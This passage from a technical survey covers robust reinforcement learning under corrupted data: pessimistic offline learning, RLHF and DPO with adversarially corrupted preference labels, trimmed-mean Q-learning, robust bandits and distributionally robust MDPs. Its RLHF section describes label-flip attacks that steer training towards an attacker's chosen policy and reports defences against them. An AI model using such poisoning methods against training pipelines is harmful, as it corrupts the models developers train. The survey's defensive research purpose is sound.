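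With partial coverage, the penalty can greatly overstate the uncertainty. It must be valid at every state-action pair, so at each pair the learner must use the least favourable set of up to 2s features. Suppose d = 10,000, s = 5, and each pair that the best policy visits has ten nonzero features, each equal to 1, spread evenly over all 10,000 across pairs. If all directions have the same coverage, the squared uncertainty is proportional to the number of the pair's nonzero features in the set. The least favourable set for a given pair contains all ten, but any fixed set of ten contains only 0.01 of them on average, so the penalty overstates the average squared uncertainty a thousandfold.

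Tran and colleagues avoid this with an actor-critic method. The actor proposes a policy, and the critic searches the value functions that fit the data for the one that gives this policy the lowest value at the start of the episode. The actor then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. In value iteration, every estimate has to be pessimistic because the policy is chosen after the values are estimated, and that choice favours overestimates. The critic evaluates a policy the actor has already proposed, so only the estimate of that policy's total value has to be pessimistic.

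For large datasets, the loss is of order H³√(κsε), but achieving this rate requires a regression method that is too slow for large problems. A faster method replaces √ε with ε^(1/4), which is 0.1 instead of 0.01 when ε = 0.0001. Even with the faster method, the critic has to solve a problem that limits the number of features, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently in general.

### Corrupted human preferences

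In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, the dataset contains comparisons instead of rewards. A person sees two trajectories (records of whole episodes) and says which is better. The usual model assumes that the probability of preferring the first is 1/(1 + e^−D), where D is the first trajectory's total reward minus the second's. If D = 1 and 1,000 people compare the two, about 731 prefer the first. Reversing 100 of those 731 answers lowers the estimate of D to 0.54, so corrupting 10% of the labels can remove almost half of the estimated difference.

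Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an adversary change the labels or the trajectories in a fraction ε of the comparisons. The learner needs ε as an input and proceeds in three steps:

1. It fits a reward function to the 1 − ε of the comparisons that agree with it best. To do so, it alternates between choosing those comparisons and refitting the function. Because trajectories may be false too, it filters out suspicious features beforehand.
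2. Without full coverage, it also keeps all other reward functions that fit the data nearly as well.
3. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these functions, using an offline learner that tolerates false transitions. It measures rewards relative to a reference policy, because comparisons reveal only differences.

The data must also cover differences in features between the compared trajectories. If both trajectories in every comparison use a feature equally, the labels contain no information about that feature's reward, however often the feature occurs.

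| What the data must cover | Growth of the loss with ε | Value at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.002 |
| The directions that the compared policy uses | ε^(1/4) | 0.1 |
| The same, with an extra condition on the policy's average features | √ε | 0.01 |

The search for the least favourable reward function requires an estimate of how the best achievable value changes with the rewards. Existing robust learners return only a policy and its value, so Mandal and colleagues have to estimate these changes from many slightly wrong values, which leads to the rate of ε^(1/4). To get the rate of √ε, they built a learner that also returns the policy's average features, which give the changes directly.

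Much of the related work assumes a weaker kind of corruption or proves less about the final policy. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) surveys earlier work, including a robust form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. That method assumes a weaker kind of corruption than Mandal and colleagues do. Another method in the survey has a guarantee for the reward model but none for the policy. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the adversary of Mandal and colleagues to problems with several agents, for ε below 1/2.

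Deliberate attacks can be more efficient than random mistakes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites attacks that steer offline training towards a chosen policy by reversing a few carefully selected labels. An attacker who can only add comparisons, not reverse existing labels, may need many more. The paper proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of reversed labels.

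### When only poor actions have many records

Pessimism favours actions with many records, even if those actions are poor, and an allowance for corruption strengthens this preference. Suppose a clean dataset has 1,000 records of an action with a mean reward of 0.9 and 99,000 of one with a mean of 0.5. After a penalty for random error alone, the lower bounds are about 0.80 and 0.49, so the learner chooses the better action. To allow for corruption, the learner also subtracts ε divided by each action's share of the records. If the designer sets ε above about 0.3%, the learner switches to the worse action and loses an average of 0.4 per decision.

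Xiao and colleagues show that worst-case guarantees don't determine whether to use pessimism. In bandits with clean data, choosing the optimistic action, the pessimistic action or the one with the highest average reward gives the same worst-case loss up to logarithmic factors. This loss is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of records of the rarest action. If the dataset covers only bad actions, optimism picks a good action while pessimism picks a bad one. They also prove that no method comes close to the best possible result on every problem.

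The argument for pessimism is that optimism has the advantage only on unusual datasets, those that cover all the bad actions well and neglect the good ones. If a random five of ten actions have many records and the rest have one each, pessimism has the better bound with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two actions, one of which has many records, the figure is only 50%. Records from experienced doctors or drivers should favour pessimism even more, because they contain many good decisions.

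Corruption is another reason to be cautious about rare actions. In the example, an adversary needs 99 times as many false records to shift the common action's average by the same amount as the rare action's.

A different objection comes from Bayesian statistics. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) judge a method by its average loss over many problems drawn from a known prior distribution. The best choice is then the action with the highest expected reward given the data. A penalty for uncertainty can only increase the average loss, or leave it unchanged if all actions are equally uncertain. This holds only if the expected reward is calculated correctly, and a calculation that treats every record as true gives the wrong value when some are false.

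Buckman and colleagues let the designer multiply the penalty by a number between 0 and 1, and find that the best value is generally neither 0 nor 1. A smaller penalty reduces underestimation of good policies but allows more overestimation. Buckman and colleagues are more critical of methods that penalise any departure from the policy that collected the data, since these may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Scaling down the part of the penalty that covers corruption has the same effect as assuming a smaller ε.

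## Replacing the average in the Bellman update with a robust estimate

A designer can replace the corrupted average with an estimator that resists outliers, instead of enlarging the bonus to allow for the average's error. Most work on such robust-estimate Bellman updates concerns Q-learning, which stores a table of Q-values and never estimates the transition probabilities. In this setting the learner faces one endless run instead of episodes, and a reward k steps ahead is weighted by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The horizon H is replaced by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

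### How a few false rewards mislead Q-learning

Suppose the learner takes action a in state x, receives the reward r and reaches x′. Q-learning then moves its estimate a small step α towards the new sample:

Q(x,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(x,a) + α · (r + γ · the largest Q(x′,a′) over all actions a′).

On clean data, the random errors average out, and the table converges to Q⋆ if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. But the update uses every reward unchanged, however extreme.

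In a problem with one state, one action, a true reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the correct Q-value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If an adversary replaces a random 5% of the rewards with some number z, the average reward becomes 0.95 + 0.05z, and the learner's Q-value converges to ten times that. It converges to 0 if z = −19 and to −1,000 if z = −2,019. If the learner knew that all true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and clipped the observed rewards to that range, the adversary could only pull the estimate down to 9.5.

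Maity and Mitra (2024) prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that Q-learning with contaminated rewards converges to the optimal Q-values of a different problem, one with the same transitions but false average rewards. These values can be arbitrarily far from Q⋆. The attack can also reverse the learner's choice. In their example, going left in some state gives a reward of 1, going right gives −1, and what follows is equally good either way. If an attacker changes 5% of each action's rewards, to −40 for left and 40 for right, the averages become −1.05 and 1.05, and the learner goes right.

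### The trimmed mean and the median of means

Suppose the learner has recorded ten rewards for some action: 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and −200. Their average is −19.1.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the numbers at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one number at each end removes −200 and 1.2 and leaves an average of 0.98. A second huge negative number would ruin the result again, so the designer has to choose the share based on the contamination rate.

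The median of means splits the numbers into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of those averages. If the numbers are paired in the order given, the five averages are 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and −99.5, and their median is 1.0. The estimate withstands two false rewards wherever they fall, but not three in different pairs.

For Q-learning, Maity and Mitra use a trimmed mean by Lugosi and Mendelson that finds the cut-offs in one half of the data and applies them to the other half. Numbers beyond a cut-off are moved to it instead of dropped. If the second-lowest and second-highest of the first five rewards serve as cut-offs (0.9 and 1.1), the −200 in the second half becomes 0.9, and the average of that half is 0.98. For M rewards with standard deviation σ, the error is at most of order

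σ · (√ε + √(log(1/δ)/M))

with probability 1 − δ. It does not depend on the size of the false rewards.

More data shrink the second term but not the first. To see why √ε has to remain, suppose 95% of the recorded rewards are 0 and 5% are 4.47. These rewards could all be genuine, with mean 0.22 and standard deviation about 1, or the true reward could always be 0 and an adversary could have invented the rest. The two means differ by 0.22 ≈ √0.05, and the learner cannot tell which is right, however much data it has. If it knew that true rewards were at most 1, it could rule out the first explanation. Clipping to a known range therefore leaves an error of order ε instead of √ε.

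### A reward for every pair at every step

Maity and Mitra's 2024 algorithm assumes a simulator that returns a reward and a next state for every state-action pair in each iteration. The adversary knows everything and may change all the rewards of an iteration by any amount, but at every point in the run it may have corrupted at most a fraction ε of the iterations so far. At ε = 0.05 it cannot strike before the twentieth. In each iteration, the learner does the following for every pair:

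1. It adds the new reward to the pair's history and computes the trimmed mean of the whole history.
2. If the result is larger in size than a threshold, it cuts the result back to the threshold.
3. It makes the usual Q-learning update, with this estimate in place of the latest reward.

The threshold is 2r̄ in the first few iterations, where r̄ is the largest possible true reward. After that, it is r̄ plus the error that the trimmed mean should have at that point. The threshold almost never takes effect. It is included because the trimmed mean has a small probability of failing badly, and the proof needs a limit on the Q-values that holds with certainty before it can bound the random errors from the next states.

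If every reward estimate is off by e, the error d of the table settles where d = γd + e, which gives d = e/(1 − γ). With e of order r̄√ε, the largest error in the table after T iterations is of order

r̄ / ((1 − γ)^2.5 · √T) + r̄√ε / (1 − γ),

up to logarithms. The first term is the known rate for Q-learning on clean data. The second remains however long the learner runs, and is 2.2r̄ for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05.

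The constants are much less favourable. The trimmed mean replaces more than a fraction 8ε of the samples at each end with the cut-off values, so it works only for ε below 1/16, and at ε = 0.05 it is close to a median. The proven constant in front of σ√ε is about 35, which raises the 2.2 to 77 in a problem whose Q-values are at most 10. If the bound r̄ on true rewards is known, clipping every reward to the range it sets and averaging gives a better guarantee, of order r̄ε/(1 − γ). The trimmed mean is worth using when true rewards have no known bound, and Maity and Mitra extend their method to that case, requiring only a finite variance.

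### Learning from a single trajectory

Few applications have such a simulator. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) study a learner that follows one trajectory and updates only the state-action pair it is visiting. A fixed behaviour policy chooses the actions. The policy must give every action a positive probability in every state, and the trajectory must keep returning to every state. Let λ be the share of steps spent at the least visited pair.

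Their contamination model is named after the statistician Peter Huber. At each step, with probability ε, an adversary who knows the whole history replaces the reward with any value it chooses. The adversary can't influence which steps are corrupted.

The algorithm, Robust Async-Q, again takes a trimmed mean of each pair's reward history. During a burn-in period, it sets all reward estimates to zero because some pairs may have too few visits. After that, it keeps estimates that lie within a threshold and replaces the rest with zero. The threshold shrinks as data come in. With 100 pairs, λ = 0.005, a million steps and δ = 0.01, the burn-in lasts about 280,000 steps.

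Two extensions make the method less demanding, at a price:

- The threshold requires a bound on the means and variances of the true rewards. If the designer has none, a power of the step number such as t⁵ can stand in for it. Even if the true bound is 1,000, t⁵ exceeds it after four steps. The Q-values are then no longer certain to stay small, only very likely to, and the proof needs a less common inequality for random sums to deal with that.
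- Successive records of a trajectory are correlated. The learner therefore keeps only every τ-th record, where τ is the mixing time (roughly, how long the run takes to forget where it started) times a logarithm. For a mixing time of 10 and a million steps, it keeps one record in 280.

The error that remains is of order σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)). Skipping records increases only the part of the error that shrinks with T, by a factor of √τ. Maity and Mitra also prove a lower bound of order σ√ε/(1 − γ), which holds even for a learner that sees every pair at every step. The proof uses two problems whose corrupted data look the same, as in the example with rewards of 4.47.

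This lower bound is proportional to the noise. If the true reward of a pair is always the same number and most of its recorded rewards are true, their median equals that number, so the error is zero.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1/λ, or 200 in the example. In a fixed dataset, corruption does the most damage where data are scarce, because the adversary can use its whole budget on one rare pair. But in the Huber model the coin flip determines which rewards are false, so a rare pair has the same share of false rewards as any other.

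### Batches and false next states

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) removes this factor by updating much less often. Its algorithm, BR-Async-Q, divides the run into about 2(log T)/(1 − γ) batches and keeps the Q-table fixed within each. At the end of a batch, it estimates the whole Bellman update from that batch's data and moves the Q-value of every state-action pair one step towards the estimate.

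The adversary may now falsify next states too. Rewards are false with probability ε_R and recorded next states with probability ε_Y, while the current state and action are always recorded correctly. For each pair, the learner needs two estimates:

- For the reward, it takes the trimmed mean and clips it to a threshold like the one in Robust Async-Q.
- For the value of the next state, it looks up each recorded next state in the frozen table, clips the values to a range that the table can never leave, and averages them.

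The clipping in the second estimate never changes anything, because a false next state is still one of the states in the table. An ordinary average is robust enough here, and its error is proportional to ε_Y, not to the square root. The error that remains is the larger of

σ√ε_R / (1 − γ) and σ̃ε_Y / (1 − γ)²,

where σ̃ is the larger of the noise level and the largest mean reward. If only rewards are false, this matches the lower bound. False next states carry a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), like the extra H in the enlarged bonus, but nobody has shown that it is necessary here.

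The following table sets all reward scales and constants to 1, with γ = 0.9, λ = 0.005 and a contamination rate of 0.01 for everything that can be false:

| Result | False data | Remaining error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 algorithm with a simulator | rewards | √ε/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| Robust Async-Q | rewards | √ε/(λ(1 − γ)) | 200 |
| BR-Async-Q | rewards, next states | larger of √ε/(1 − γ) and ε/(1 − γ)² | 1 |
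| Lower bound | rewards | √ε/(1 − γ) | 1 |

BR-Async-Q needs very long runs because every batch must contain enough visits to every state-action pair. With 100 pairs and δ = 0.01, its guarantee applies only to runs of at least about 150 million steps. The proof also assumes that the state at each step is drawn independently. Maity and Mitra expect the result to extend to a single trajectory if the learner skips records in the same way. On a trajectory, though, a learner that always sees its current state correctly could see the true next state one step later, so false next states matter mainly when the records are separate.

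The corruption model for both asynchronous methods allows any corruption rate ε below 1/2, but their trimmed mean discards more than a fraction 12ε of the samples at each end, so it works only when ε is below about 4%.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

Sometimes the learner only has to evaluate a given policy. The standard method is temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), which makes the same kind of update without the maximum over actions. With linear features, it adjusts a parameter vector instead of a table. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) shows that under contamination TD(0) converges to 1 − ε times the correct vector plus ε times a vector the adversary can choose freely.

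Rewards enter this update only through the product of the reward and the features of the current state. The robust version therefore estimates the average of that product, separately for each feature. A robust average of the rewards alone would not show which states they came from. The estimator is a median of means over every τ-th record. If the norm of the vector of estimates exceeds a threshold, the algorithm resets the vector to zero.

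The √ε in this case comes from the number of buckets. The method uses at least twelve buckets for every false reward it expects, so that most buckets are clean. At ε = 0.01, a bucket can hold only about eight rewards, and its average has a standard deviation of about 0.35σ. If the true rewards are skewed, the median of these averages can differ from the mean by an amount of this order. More data adds buckets but does not make them larger.

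The expected squared error falls as 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, until a term of order ε remains, so the error itself levels off at order √ε. This remaining error depends on ε, σ and γ in the same way as a lower bound of order σ√ε/(1 − γ). The upper bound also grows with the number of features and when the policy rarely visits some feature directions, but it is unknown whether this growth is unavoidable.

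### Compared with the enlarged bonus

An enlarged bonus works only if feedback is bounded and total corruption is limited. One false reward of −1,000,000 would exceed any reasonable tolerance, whereas a trimmed mean would discard it. A constant contamination rate also eventually exceeds any fixed limit, because false rewards keep accumulating. At ε = 0.05, a million steps contain 50,000 false rewards. With 100 state-action pairs, a tolerance of 50,000 would add about five million to the tabular regret bound.

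Robust estimates work only if a clear majority of the rewards at every state-action pair are true. The 110 false rewards that made UCB fail were about 0.01% of the run, but they were all the learner received from the better arm, and no estimator can recover a mean from false data alone. A larger bonus would make the learner return to that arm and collect true rewards. If the first 110 rewards from an arm are false and the rest are true, the learner must pull it 2,200 times to reduce the false share to 5%.

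Robust Q-learning does not direct exploration. In a combination lock with 4 actions and 10 steps, a behaviour policy that acts at random takes the rewarded action about once in ten million steps. With λ that small, the formula for Robust Async-Q gives a burn-in of more than ten billion steps.

The guarantees also measure different things. The bounds for robust Q-learning limit the error of the final table, but not the reward lost during learning. If the behaviour policy keeps choosing poor actions at random, that loss grows in proportion to T even when the table is accurate. The method therefore suits training in a simulator or from logged runs with wide coverage, where mistakes during learning do little harm.

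### Robust means inside UCB

For bandits, several algorithms combine a robust estimate with optimism. Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, let an adversary replace rewards by arbitrary numbers after seeing the learner's action, as long as at most a fraction ε of each arm's rewards is false at any time. Their algorithm, crUCB, pulls the arm with the highest value of

trimmed mean + (σ/(1 − 2α)) · √(4 log t / N(a)),

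where α ≥ ε is the share trimmed at each end. The error due to contamination does not appear in the bonus. The proven bound on it is the same for every arm, so adding it would not change the ranking.

The regret is of order σ√(AT log T), as for UCB on clean data, but only if α is small compared with the smallest gap. For a gap of 0.4, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, α can be at most about 0.5%. For larger α, the bound gains a term of order ασT/(1 − 4α), which is linear in T. Some of this linear growth is unavoidable, because an adversary that can shift averages by more than the gap can make two arms look the same forever. Maity and Mitra cite a proof by Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019) that a constant contamination rate ε forces regret of order εT in the worst case.

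The limit for each arm matters as much as the estimator because it rules out the attack with 110 false rewards. Niss and Tewari ran simulations that broke this limit by putting all the false rewards at the start, and every algorithm they tested did poorly, including their own.

*Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) studies errors that occur without an adversary. Its example is a beekeeper who counts dead mites by hand to compare treatments and sometimes miscounts badly. Each reward is false with probability ε, regardless of the learner's past actions. HuberUCB replaces the average with Huber's estimator, which minimises the Huber loss and so limits the influence of extreme values. Its exploration bonus includes a constant term proportional to ε and another for the estimator's bias when rewards are skewed. An arm's bonus is infinite until the arm has been pulled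 on the order of log t times, because the estimator has no guarantee with fewer pulls.

For moderate gaps, the number of pulls of a poor arm grows like (log T) · σ²/g², where

g = Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ

is the gap that contamination leaves. With Δ = 0.4, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, g is 0.33, so the learner needs about 1.5 times as many pulls as on clean data. Logarithmic regret at a constant rate does not contradict the result of Kapoor and colleagues, which concerns the worst case over all gaps. For some reward distributions with these values of σ and ε, contamination can hide a gap of 0.05 completely.

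The trimmed mean can also be used with a fixed budget. If at most c̄ rewards are false, their share among N pulls of an arm is at most c̄/N, so the designer can set α = c̄/N, which shrinks as N grows. Under Niss and Tewari's error bound, the extra bonus needed is then about 4σ√(6 log t) · c̄/N once N is well above 2c̄. This has the same form as the enlarged bonus, but the false rewards may be of any size and may all come at the start. With σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the term is about 18 times as large as the c̄/N that suffices when a false reward can be off by at most 1. The trimmed mean is undefined until an arm has 2c̄ pulls, so the learner has to keep pulling the arm until then.

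*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a robust mean in UCBVI for MDPs where several agents learn together and some may send arbitrary reports. Its algorithm, BYZAN-UCBVI, uses the WEIGHTED-CLIQUE estimator to combine batches of unequal size. A pessimistic counterpart, BYZAN-PEVI, handles fixed datasets. Because the reports come from separate agents, the learner can compare them. A single learner cannot make this comparison if an adversary falsifies everything it records about a rarely visited state-action pair, and it still needs an exploration bonus large enough to make it revisit that pair.

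## Planning for the worst case in the Bellman update

In reinforcement learning, "robust" can also describe a policy that still works when the environment differs from the one it was trained in. Engineers often train a robot in a simulator and then use it in a building, where the floors are more slippery and the motors weaker than in the simulation. The policy may then fail even if every record from the simulator is correct. A worst-case Bellman update prepares for this by planning for the least favourable model in a set around the nominal one. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it separately in 2005.

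### The lowest value in the set

For each state-action pair, the designer chooses an uncertainty set U(x,a), which contains all next-state distributions within a distance ρ of the nominal distribution p⋆(x,a). The robust Bellman equation is

Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + the lowest value of Σ p(x′) · V(x′) over all p in U(x,a),

where V(x) is again the largest Q(x,a) over all actions. With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary Bellman update.

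One common distance is total variation, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The ordinary expected value is 9. If ρ = 0.1, the worst model in the set gives the better state a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, so the expected value falls to 0.8 · 10 = 8.

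With many states, searching over whole distributions at every update would be slow. Chen and colleagues give an equivalent formula, called the dual form, with only one unknown number m:

the largest value of Σ p⋆(x′) · min{V(x′), m} − ρ · (m − lowest V), for m between the lowest and the highest next-state value.

In the example this is 0.9m − 0.1m = 0.8m, which is largest at m = 10 and again gives 8. The cap m matters when there are more than two values. If the next states are worth 10, 6 and 0, with probabilities 0.05, 0.85 and 0.1, the worst model takes all of the 0.05 from the best state and another 0.05 from the middle one. The value is then 0.8 · 6 = 4.8, which the formula also gives at m = 6.

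A designer can also replace the hard limit with a penalty of β for each unit of probability moved. For total variation, the update then caps every next-state value at β above the lowest one. With β = 8, the value in the first example is 0.9 · 8 = 7.2.

### Why the sets are rectangular

The recursion finds the worst distribution separately for every state-action pair. This is correct only if the choice at one pair doesn't restrict the choice at another. Researchers call such a set (s,a)-rectangular. (In the weaker s-rectangular form, only the choices in different states have to be independent.)

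In practice, the uncertainty at different steps is often linked. Suppose a boat has to cross two stretches of a lake, and the wind blows from the same unknown side all day. A west wind gives the boat a 90% chance of crossing the first stretch and a 70% chance of crossing the second, and an east wind reverses these chances. Either way, the boat has a 63% chance of crossing both. A rectangular set also allows the wind to change between stretches, so in the worst case the boat has a 70% chance on each and a 49% chance overall. The designer accepts this extra caution because the recursion makes planning fast.

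### The shape of the set

The χ² distance between p and p⋆ is the sum of (p − p⋆)²/p⋆ over the next states. In the example with values 10 and 0, the worst case in a χ² set is the mean minus √(ρ · variance), or 9 − √(0.1 · 9) ≈ 8.05 for ρ = 0.1. This is close to the 8 for total variation, but the two sets differ more on rare events. If the bad state has a nominal probability of 0.001, the χ² set allows it to rise to about 0.011, while the total-variation set allows 0.101.

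The difference affects how much data a learner needs. A learner that has never seen the bad state estimates its probability as 0. Every distribution in the χ² set around that estimate also gives the bad state probability 0, so the learner computes a worst-case value of 10 instead of the correct 9.89. This error of 0.11 is eleven times the error in the ordinary expected value. With total variation, the worst-case error is only 0.01, because distributions in that set can assign probability to any state.

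Chen and colleagues compare the total-variation and χ² sets for a learner that can query a simulator at any state-action pair. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the learner needs about a tenth as much data with the total-variation set as in an ordinary MDP, and at least about ten times as much with the χ² set. Total variation helps because the worst model can send the learner to the worst state with probability 0.1 at every step, so the values of any two states differ by at most about 9, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary MDP.

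### Exploring with a worst-case update

Without a simulator, the learner has to explore the training environment itself. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, combine the worst-case update with an exploration bonus. They first posted the paper in August 2025 and later renamed it *ORVIT*, after the new name of its algorithm, optimistic robust value iteration. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

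1. It estimates the transition probabilities p̂ from all past episodes.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes an upper estimate for every pair: the worst-case update around p̂, plus a bonus, capped at H. It also computes a lower estimate by subtracting the bonus.
3. It follows the actions with the highest upper estimates and adds the episode to its data.

The lower estimates enter the bonus for the χ² set but don't rank the actions. This bonus is larger where the upper and lower estimates for the next state are far apart.

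This update is pessimistic about the later environment and optimistic about what the learner has not yet measured. Suppose the bonus is 15/√N in the example with a worst-case value of 8. The upper estimate is 9.5 after 100 visits and 8.15 after 10,000. It approaches 8 rather than 9 because more data about the simulator do not reduce the uncertainty about how the building differs from it.

Ghosh and colleagues judge the learner by robust regret, the sum over episodes of the gap between the best achievable worst-case value and the worst-case value of the policy used. Minimizing robust regret can conflict with minimizing regret on the nominal MDP. Suppose one action is worth 9 on the nominal MDP but less than 8.5 in the worst case, and another is worth 8.5 for certain. A learner with low robust regret takes the second action and loses 0.5 on the nominal MDP each time.

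For the χ² set, their bound on robust regret over K episodes is of order √(H⁴(1+ρ)SAK). To find a policy within ε of the best worst-case value, the learner needs on the order of

H⁵(1+ρ)SA/ε²

steps. With 100 state-action pairs, H = 10, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 1, that is about ten million steps, or a million episodes, without constants and logarithms. They also state a lower bound of the same order. At very small ρ that lower bound must be too high by a factor of √H, because the problem is then almost an ordinary MDP, for which a regret of order √(H³SAK) is achievable.

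For sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common distance, the sample complexity contains a factor of exp(2H²). At H = 10 this is about 10⁸⁷, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

### States that matter only in the worst case

The learner collects data under the nominal model but is scored under the worst one. A state that it almost never visits in training may be common in the worst case, so the learner has to act well there with hardly any data. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this an information deficit in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*. They measure it by the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and states, of the probability of being in a state under the worst model to the probability under the nominal one. Their algorithm, ORBIT, also adds a bonus to a worst-case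 update. Its robust regret grows with the square root of this ratio, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid that growth.

Earlier work on total-variation sets assumed a "fail state" that gives no reward and that the learner cannot leave, like the sink in the combination lock. The worst model in the set shifts as much probability to that state as the set allows. The learner's actions there make no difference, so it doesn't need experience of acting in that state.

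A chain of coin flips is a counterexample to the claim by Ghosh and colleagues that their bounds need no such assumption and that rarely visited states cause no difficulty for χ² sets. Suppose the learner has to pass 20 points. At each point, under the nominal model, it moves with probability 1/2 to a state where it collects a reward at every remaining step, and otherwise continues to the next point. If it passes all 20, it reaches a final state, where one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward.

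A χ² set with ρ = 1 contains the model in which every coin lands the wrong way. In the worst case the learner therefore always reaches the last state, and only its action there affects its score. In training it reaches that state about once in a million episodes. Over 250,000 episodes, it has a 79% chance of never seeing the last state, and its expected robust regret is at least about 98,000. Each state added to the chain doubles the number of episodes over which the learner has the same chance of never seeing the last state. The bound of Ghosh and colleagues grows only polynomially in H and S, so the regret exceeds it when the chain is long enough.

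With a small radius, the problem is much milder. At ρ = 0.05, the set can turn a probability of 95% into certainty. A learner gets through 40 such steps in about one of every 7 training episodes, and through 80 in about one of every 50.

### Two small games

Ghosh and colleagues used this radius and these horizons for χ² sets in their experiments. In the Gambler's problem, a player bets on biased coin flips until the money reaches a target or runs out, or until time is up. In Frozen Lake, the learner crosses a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes. Ghosh and colleagues compared their algorithm with ORBIT and ordinary UCBVI, averaging over ten runs of about 2,000 episodes. Their algorithm had the lowest robust regret in both games and needed the fewest episodes to reach a given accuracy. Its lead over UCBVI was larger at H = 80 than at H = 40.

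The comparison with UCBVI is somewhat one-sided, since UCBVI plans for the nominal model and the score depends on the worst-case model. The experiments also provide little evidence about the published bonus. If its unspecified constants were set to 1, one term of the χ² bonus in the Gambler's problem would still exceed the cap of H after 2,000 visits, so the runs must have used much smaller constants.

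He and colleagues tested trained policies in deliberately changed environments. In a small simulated MDP, the ordinary policy's reward fell steeply as the change grew, and all the robust policies did better once the change exceeded 0.6 on the paper's scale. In Frozen Lake, the robust policies did better in most cases. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends the study of robust regret from tables to more general function classes.

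### When the training data are false

In all of these experiments, the training data were correct. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish their problem from learning with corrupted data and call the two "not directly comparable". The earlier example with two actions bears this out. The first pays 0.5 and leads to a state worth 0.2, and the second leads to a state worth 1 or 0. With 20 false records in 100, the estimated chance of the better state drops from 0.8 to 0.6. With total-variation sets, the values are:

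| Data and update | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| True data, ordinary update | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| True data, worst case with ρ = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| False data, ordinary update | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| False data, worst case with ρ = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| False data, worst case with ρ = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The second action is better under both the ordinary and the worst-case update when the data are true. With false data, the ordinary learner wrongly prefers the first action by 0.10, and the worst-case update with ρ = 0.1 increases that lead to 0.18. Its uncertainty set is centred on the wrong model and doesn't contain the true one. Raising ρ to 0.2 brings the true model into the set, but the learner still chooses the first action, now by 0.26.

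If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the policy's real value is no lower than the computed one. This helps when false records make an action look too good. Suppose they raise a poor action's estimated value from 0.5 to 0.7, and the alternative gives an immediate reward of 0.6. An ordinary learner takes the poor action. A robust learner with ρ = 0.2 gives that action a worst-case value of 0.5 and takes the alternative. A pessimistic penalty in offline learning has the same effect.

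The uncertainty set contains the true model only if the radius at each state-action pair is at least the share of false records there, plus an allowance for random error. If the designer doesn't know which pairs the adversary will corrupt and uses one radius everywhere, that radius has to fit the worst-affected pair. This can make the learner too cautious in long problems. In a combination lock with ten states in a row, the learner needs nine correct transitions to reach the final reward of 1. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case model sends it to the sink 10% of the time at each transition, so the lock's worst-case value is only 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. If an exit is worth 0.5, the learner takes it and loses 0.5 per episode on the nominal MDP, even if all its data are true.

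These sets also cover only transitions. A bandit has no next state, so the worst-case update changes nothing, and the same 110 false rewards still mislead UCB.

A learner facing both false records and a changed environment can use both corrections. For a total-variation set, the limit on how far false records can shift the ordinary value also applies to the worst-case value, so the term c̄H²/N from the enlarged bonus restores optimism here too. In the table, an allowance of 0.2 for the 20 false records raises the second action's worst-case value from 0.50 to 0.70, its value on true data. The bonus of Ghosh and colleagues has no such term and covers only random error.

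### Caution that fades as data accumulate

An exploration bonus is largest at the start, when the learner knows least, so its first policies may not be cautious at all. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, object to this. They want the learner to be careful while it learns and to end up with the best policy for the true environment.

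The learner keeps a posterior distribution over possible transition models and updates it with every observed transition. In the Bellman update, it replaces the expected next-state value with a quantile of that value under the posterior. At the 10% quantile, the posterior probability that the true value is higher is 90%. Quantile levels below one half penalize uncertainty, and levels above one half reward it.

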